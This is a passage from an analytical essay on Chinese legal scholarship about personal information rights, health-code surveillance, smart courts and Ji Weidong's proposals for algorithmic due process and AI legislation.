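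Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* ("A Constitutional Justification of the Right to Personal Information"), doubts that consent protects people much, because users must usually accept a company's terms or give up the service. Even a careful reader cannot foresee what someone might learn by combining many harmless pieces of data. Zhang therefore argues that the right should protect the free development of a person's character and restrain conduct that seriously interferes with it, rather than treat information as a possession that its owner controls. Once a company has the data, encrypting it or removing names may help more than a right to inspect it.

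Wang puts more weight on individual control and regards consent as the main condition for using personal information. Zhang argues that an official body needs legal authority to process personal information even when the person consents. His approach is more useful for analysing government surveillance, because citizens rarely have a real choice about dealing with the state.

Zhang finds the law weakest at this point. It requires state bodies to act within the powers and procedures set by other laws, but those procedures are far from complete. The statute on identity cards, for example, mostly requires officials to keep information confidential and barely addresses the risks at other stages of its use. When a state body breaches its duties, it can be ordered to correct the breach and those responsible can be disciplined internally, remedies that Zhang considers seriously inadequate.

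Wang reads the law more hopefully. He thinks the right to sue after a refused request also applies to state bodies, through an administrative lawsuit. On his reading, the woman with the red code could ask for her record and go to court if the agency withheld it. This is better than having no claim, but she could sue only after a refusal. She would have no quick way to challenge the colour itself, and her quarantine would probably end before the court ruled.

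### A constitutional right, a human right or property

The words "in accordance with the Constitution" entered the law only in its third draft. The legislative committee that supported them cited the constitution's clauses on human rights, personal dignity and the privacy of correspondence, but did not say which was the main basis.

Zhang concludes that the right to personal information is a bundle of constitutional rights. The constitution does not mention it by name, but scholars can derive it from existing clauses. He keeps the rights in the bundle separate because the constitution protects them differently. Only police and prosecutors may inspect correspondence, and only for national security or criminal investigation. The dignity clause has no comparable test for most kinds of interference. He warns that if lawyers merged them into one general right, the state might escape the stricter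 rule on correspondence.

Wang also derives the right from the constitution. He notes that Chinese courts cannot apply these clauses directly, so their protection depends on national legislation. Ji's theory of procedure faced the same problem.

In *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑* ("The Constitutional Logic of Protecting Data Rights"), Zheng Xianjun (2024) worries that many scholars weaken the right further by deriving it from the state's duty to protect people. Zheng objects that such a duty does not by itself let anyone resist the state, and wants a right of defence against public power, with a core that even the legislature may not infringe. Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the Rights Model"), similarly argues that an individual needs a claim against someone in particular, because a mere "right to have information protected" leaves open who owes what to whom.

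Other scholars wanted to give data rights a higher status. In 2019 Ma Changshan proposed a fourth generation of human rights for the digital age, in addition to the three that lawyers commonly recognize: civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and collective rights such as development. Liu Zhiqiang, in *论"数字人权"不构成第四代人权* ("'Digital Human Rights' Are Not a Fourth Generation of Human Rights"), replies that the existing generations can cover any new claims about data. He also argues that "digital human rights" have no moral foundation of their own and don't meet the standards for a basic right that the constitution doesn't name.

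Liu accepts that people have legal rights over their data, and cites the Civil Code's provisions on access, correction and deletion. He disagrees with Ma mainly about how high these rights rank. Calling them a new generation of rights would be a powerful slogan, but it would give a person with a red code no remedy beyond what an ordinary right, properly enforced, could provide. The dispute over their constitutional status matters more in practice, because it affects what the legislature may do.

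Ji's question about economic value leads to a different dispute, between those whose activity helps to produce data and those who process it. A national policy known as the "Twenty Data Measures" recognises the interests of both. People and businesses that help to produce data may obtain or transfer it, and processors may manage the data they lawfully hold. Shen Weixing (2025), in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* ("Rights and Duties between Data Sources and Data Processors"), builds a property scheme from this policy. Both sides may hold the same data at once, which is possible because copying data does not take it away from anyone.

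*数据确权的宪法之维* ("The Constitutional Dimension of Data Ownership"; Cheng Mai, 2025) treats such schemes as a constitutional matter as well. Every side can find support in the constitution's basic commitments, so these cannot settle the dispute by themselves. The parties also need a shared way of balancing their claims. Cheng notes that government bodies have their own interests in the outcome. This is a serious complication, because the state then writes the rules for an asset it also wants to use.

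Data ownership answers Ji's question about who profits, but it does little to address surveillance. A resident could own every record that a health code used and still be barred from the station.

### Is the rule of law itself changing?

Ji's boldest claim is that digital monitoring amounts to a profound change, perhaps a revolution, in the model of the rule of law. He thinks legal scholars will have to shift attention from norms to facts and from logical deduction to evidence.

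Miao argues that algorithms give authoritarian rulers a way to supervise their own officials and to adjust rewards and penalties to each person's behaviour. They also make political choices look technical. People can recognise a law that restricts travel as a political act and oppose it, but a change of colour on a screen looks like a scientific finding. In Miao's account, algorithms support the law in routine matters and bypass it in politically sensitive ones, but they do not replace it, and the statutes stay formally in force.

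This narrower claim fits the evidence better than Ji's talk of revolution. China passed its main statute on personal information a year after his article, so written norms were growing along with surveillance. Zhang finds that the statute does little to control state bodies, which is also what one would expect from Miao's account. Evidence also cannot replace norms in the way Ji's forecast might suggest. Facts can show how often a health code was wrong, but a court still needs a rule to decide how much error is acceptable when a code is used to confine someone to their home.

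Miao exaggerates when she writes that algorithms apply orders uniformly and remove local officials' discretion. The red codes in Zhengzhou show that discretion can move from the guard at the gate to whoever controls the database, where the public is less likely to see it. The social credit system is also a weaker example than the health code, because many of its penalties follow from a court or agency decision that a person can identify and contest.

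The Taiwanese legal scholar Chiou Wen-tsong (2025), in *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰* ("Rule-of-Law Challenges of Data-Driven Decisions in Smart Government"), separates AI systems that imitate legal decisions from those that search data for hidden correlations. A government can use the first kind within the rule of law, under certain conditions. The second kind is more dangerous because it keeps producing new reasons to intervene in people's lives, which expands official power in ways that existing legal principles cannot control.

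A health code that turns red after a positive test is close to the imitating kind, because officials can state the rule and a judge can check it. Predicting motives belongs to the searching kind. Ji's claim about the rule of law is therefore strongest for prediction. But his main Chinese example, the health code, mostly enforced rules about infection and contact that a government could have published.

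## Holding algorithms to account through courts, procedure and a social contract

Ji proposes to restrain algorithmic power by combining legal and technical due process, based on a prior agreement about values. He developed much of this proposal for the courts, which use algorithms themselves and may also have to judge how others use them.

### Why China built smart courts

A smart court is a Chinese court that uses digital systems to manage cases, monitor proceedings or assist judgment. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, Ji traces the enthusiasm for such courts to corruption and the abuse of discretion, which had shaken confidence in judges and led people to hope that computers would be more neutral and predictable. Chinese courts therefore adopted big data and AI quickly, and in Ji's view hastily. Cui (2017), the president of Shanghai's High People's Court, makes the official case for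 AI in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, presenting it as the next step in modernising the city's courts.

Ji grants that these systems can help courts decide similar cases in the same way. Software used throughout a case also applies its rules rigidly and gives outsiders fewer chances to influence the judge. Ji's earlier interviews about bribery give him reason to count this as a gain for the rule of law.

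Ji wrote about AI and judicial power in the journal *Oriental Law* in 2018, and set out the dangers the next year in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"). If algorithms fix the issues and the steps of reasoning beforehand, the parties have less to argue about, the judge has less to decide, and the hearing becomes a formality. Statistics can correct one judge's error, but they may preserve errors that many judges share, including discrimination. He adds that Chinese court data were poor and inconsistent.

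Ji uses the term "algorithmic dictatorship" for a paradox in courts' use of AI. Courts adopt AI to remove personal bias, but they may end up with decisions that nobody can explain and that can be just as arbitrary. By 2025 he was also warning that opaque systems help people avoid responsibility, since a judge can blame the software for a bad recommendation and its supplier can point out that the judge signed the judgment.

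Ma Changshan takes a similar view in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effect of Judicial AI and Its Limits", 2020). He thinks AI can advance formal justice, the even application of rules, but can hardly deliver a just result in a difficult case. He wants regulation of the algorithms and a remedy for people they harm.

### A design for legal argument by computer

In his 2019 article, Ji asks how a computer could support legal argumentation as well as the simpler work of applying a rule to facts. He does not conclude that courts should give up AI. Applying a rule is deduction, which suits a computer because it happens inside a closed system, but argumentation is open-ended. The parties justify only what is in dispute, anyone who disagrees must give reasons, and a conclusion stands once nobody objects further.

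The design starts from general clauses, vague provisions such as the duty of good faith, which let judges adapt the law to new situations. Lawyers would break each clause into narrower principles and add meta-rules for when each principle applies and how strongly. One principle of good faith stops people from going back on statements that others have relied on. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant for years that she may pay late, then sues to evict her for doing so. Under Ji's meta-rules, the court compares what she would lose if he could change his position with what he would lose if he could not. Her case is stronger if the assurance lasted a long time or if she would otherwise have no remedy. If he is pursuing an improper aim, the court has reason to protect her even if he would suffer a considerable loss.

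The next step is a catalogue of 64 standard points of argument, which Ji takes from a list the German jurist Gerhard Struck published in 1971. They include hearing the other side, giving the accused the benefit of the doubt, and drawing lots for things that cannot be divided. The list helps a lawyer or a program find arguments, but it does not rank them. Under Struck's third point, judges must read exceptions narrowly, while his forty-sixth allows exceptions in extreme hardship. The landlord could cite one and the tenant the other. Ji concedes that the catalogue is untidy and is a subjective hypothesis.

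The parties then need a protocol for exchanging these points. Its basic unit, which Ji takes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, consists of a claim, the relevant facts, the grounds, the proof, any rebuttal and a measure of the argument's strength. A party may make a claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, offer an argument or a rebuttal, or withdraw. Further rules divide the opportunities to speak and the burden of proof between the parties.

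Finally, the system needs values and weights. Ji draws on the Japanese jurist Hirata, who in 2006 began expressing legal value judgments as a mathematical function. In a civil case, the function scores a decision for fairness, impartiality, speed and economy, then combines the scores. Since these aims can conflict, someone has to decide how much each one counts.

### A worked example

Ji uses six points of argument, A to F, to show how a computer might set such weights. A line joins two points when lawyers connect them by logic or rhetoric. His figures imply seven lines: A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest method ranks the points by their number of lines, which puts C first with four.

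Ji then applies a method that the sociologist Phillip Bonacich devised for social networks, in which a link to a well-connected point counts for more. Each point's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores. F has links to D and E, which scored 3 each, so F now scores 6. D and E each get 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and overtake C, which gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. As the calculation is repeated, the ratios between the scores approach fixed values.

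| Point | Number of lines | After one round | After two rounds | Final weight (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 26 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 23 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 23 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Ji gives C a final weight of 0.89, which puts it third. This seems to be a mistake, since 0.89 (8/9) is C's score after one round. When the calculation is completed, C, D and E tie exactly.

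So C leads on a simple count, falls behind after one round, leads again after two and ends in a tie. Mathematics cannot determine which of these methods a court should use. Someone must also decide beforehand which points are connected, so the dispute about values continues in the design of the diagram. A lawyer who wants C to win need only persuade the designers to add a line between C and F.

Ji also suggests weighting principles by how often judgments, news media and online discussions mention them. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, since a right would receive a low weight just because courts seldom enforce it. A government that influences the media would also influence the weights. Ji points to a network study by James Fowler and colleagues, which ranked precedents using 26,681 American judicial opinions from 1791 to 2005. Such a ranking can show which cases later judges relied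 on, but not whether they were right to do so.

Ji accepts part of this objection. He writes that where people disagree about values, they have to talk until they reach a consensus or a compromise. His system therefore depends on the process of argument that it is supposed to assist.

In 2019, Ji thought computers lacked the common sense for real legal argument. Today's language models can discuss everyday situations and draft a case for either side, so courts no longer need a handmade catalogue to get useful arguments from a machine. The catalogue still has the advantage that a litigant can read its published weights and object to them, which nobody can do with the billions of weights inside a neural network.

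### Technical due process

In her 2008 article "Technological Due Process", the American legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed applying due process to software. Her examples included public benefit systems that stopped people's payments without notice. Ji cites her work, and in 2023 he wrote his own article on algorithmic dictatorship and procedural fairness.

Ji insists that due process consists of institutions that let people argue freely and as equals, and is not itself a computer program. But software now carries out many legal procedures, so the code must also meet the demands of fair procedure. If a city uses a program to detect benefit fraud, for example, technical due process covers who wrote the program and who controls those people, whether anyone had to justify the program before the city used it, and how the city corrects it when it goes wrong. It also covers the duties of internet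 intermediaries and the limits on digital surveillance and online searches. Ji calls all this the regulation of code. If this regulation is set out in law, technical and legal due process can work together.

This is a useful list of demands, but Ji does not say which body should enforce them. The benefit claimant still needs to know where to complain, how soon she will get an answer and whether her payments continue in the meantime.

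Ji also wants different AI systems to share power and check one another, much as the branches of a government do. A second system can catch some of the first one's errors, but two programs that the same ministry buys and runs don't have the independence of a court. A court can restrain a ministry because it has its own legal authority and does not take orders from the minister. Programs trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes.

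### Reciprocity and the Global Digital Compact

Ji holds that people need some agreement on values before they can design a fair procedure. The designers of a fraud-detection program, for example, must decide how many honest claimants they may wrongly accuse for each cheat they catch, and giving each claimant a hearing does not settle that.

In *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新*, Ji looks for such an agreement in the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of reciprocity, in which he finds three layers. In the first, people cooperate simply because each of them gains. The second combines mutual benefit with mutual contribution, so that the better placed provide for the worse placed. The third is altruism. Ji connects reciprocity with Rawls's difference principle, which requires inequalities to be arranged so that the least advantaged do as well as possible. He thinks this principle makes it possible to move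 from distributing wealth to distributing risk.

That last step is clearly useful for algorithms. A fraud detection program may be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about people who cannot afford to lose a month's payment. Reciprocity gives those people grounds to object. It does not settle what error rate the law should allow, and Ji admits that Rawls's theory gives no clear principles for legislation or institutional design.

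Five years later, Ji placed his hopes in the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed in 2021. Ji summarised the UN's 2023 policy brief, which called for an advisory mechanism on digital human rights, an internet that remains a global public good, stronger accountability for platforms, common principles for data and flexible governance of AI. He described the compact as a possible new social contract against a Leviathan that combines sovereignty with algorithms. Writing before its adoption, he left open whether it could restrain that power.

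The UN General Assembly adopted the compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a resolution called the Pact for the Future. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments or companies, and no court can enforce it. It calls for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, which can inform governments and put some pressure on them but cannot give them orders.

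The compact is also an odd social contract, because governments made it with one another and the individuals it should protect are not parties to it. A citizen cannot sue her own government for breaking it.

### Who could enforce these demands against the state?

Chinese courts are an obvious candidate for holding algorithms to account, but digital systems have also changed how courts supervise judges. Fan Chuanming, who teaches at Ji's university, examines this change in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Panoptic View"). Court managers used to supervise a case mainly before and after the judge handled it. Now software divides the case into visible stages and records what the judge does at each one, so supervisors can follow the work as it happens. Fan compares the result to the Panopticon. He finds that this supervision encourages regular procedure but pushes judges towards a merely formal uniformity,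 partly because their performance reviews reward such uniformity.

Fan's account weakens Ji's claim that computerised courts resist interference. The software may stop litigants from bribing a judge, but it allows the judge's superiors to interfere. A judge who has to decide whether a government algorithm is lawful may therefore be watched by people who can affect her career. China also has no constitutional court to which she could refer the matter.

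Zhang Qingbo expects little from later review for other reasons. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("The Rule-of-Law Risks of Digital Empowerment in Government Regulation and Responses Thereto", 2025), he observes that a court may be unable to undo the harm and that reviewers without technical knowledge tend to defer to the agency. He would put most of the safeguards at the start.

Zhang would forbid full automation for administrative detention and for any decision that needs discretion. People could refuse automation for other serious decisions, such as closing a business, under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Before an adverse decision, the system would send the person the facts, the legal rule, the proposed result and a link to evidence such as photographs. It would explain in plain language which factors the algorithm considered and how much each counted. The person could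 reply to a human official, who would have to accept a sound objection or give reasons for rejecting it. If health codes had followed these rules, someone facing a red code could have learned which record caused it before a guard turned her away.

The agency would also have to publish a list of its automated decisions and justify each use. Outside specialists would test the data and code, and their reports would be public. Officials would check a program's predictions against actual evidence, and tamper-proof records would let them reconstruct each decision.

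Zhang shows that some of what Ji demands already exists in Europe. In Finland, people must set and publish the rules for automated decisions beforehand, and those decisions cannot use machine learning. In France, a person can ask how far an algorithm influenced a decision and what weight it gave to each factor. German law bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion. Governments can therefore meet many of Ji's demands, provided they accept less automation than the technology allows.

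Zhang's proposals are far more practical than Ji's, but most of them depend on an agency restraining itself, and a published audit does little if the agency can ignore it. Early safeguards reduce the number of cases that reach a court, but they still need an outside body that can suspend a system when officials skip them. Zhang does not propose one.

### China's AI legislation

A statute could create such a body, but by June 2026 China was still preparing to draft a general AI law. Scholars had already published two drafts in quick succession, but the law's aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute, according to the introduction to *人工智能法* ("An AI Law"), a 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. MLex reported in *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* that the national legislature planned to step up its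 research on AI legislation that year.

For now, China regulates AI through its general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through narrower rules for particular uses. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun describe these rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) ("A Panorama of China's AI Regulations"). Since March 2022, services that recommend content have had to explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch off personalisation. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Rules on synthetic media followed in 2023, and rules on AI that imitates human interaction in 2026.

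These rules meet some of Ji's demands, since they require explanation and some prior checking. But they apply to those who provide services to the public or supply the technology. The rules give the state more knowledge of companies' algorithms without giving citizens similar knowledge of the state's algorithms.

Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, wants the future law to start instead from the difference between what an AI system can do and how well it understands and judges. Sun (2026) argues in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China") that the danger arises when these two do not suit the task. A highly skilled system that cannot explain its decisions may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Sun criticises the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by their use and their effect on rights, because this overlooks how their abilities develop. He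 also thinks people exaggerate the danger when they imagine every risk of AI arriving at once.

His proposal sorts uses into four groups:

| Area | What the law should put first |
|---|---|
| Courts and education | Human judgment, ahead of efficiency |
| Medicine, driving and the military | Strict standards for both ability and judgment |
| Finance and public governance | Fairness, audits and proper procedure |
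| Media and industry | Efficiency, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

Sun would keep legal responsibility mainly with the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. This is a good answer to Ji's worry about blame passing to a machine, because a court that uses a program would remain answerable for the result. Sun's belief that current systems act well but reason poorly is less secure, because AI can now prove difficult theorems. If a law reserves judgment for humans only until machines reason well, it might not reserve it for long. Ji's theory of procedure offers a more durable reason for human judges, which is that the parties need someone who must listen to them, give reasons and answer for the decision.

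Sun's scheme puts courts and government in the groups with the strictest requirements for human control and fair procedure, as Ji would want. But Sun does not say who would decide that a ministry had put its own system in the wrong group, or who could make the ministry stop.
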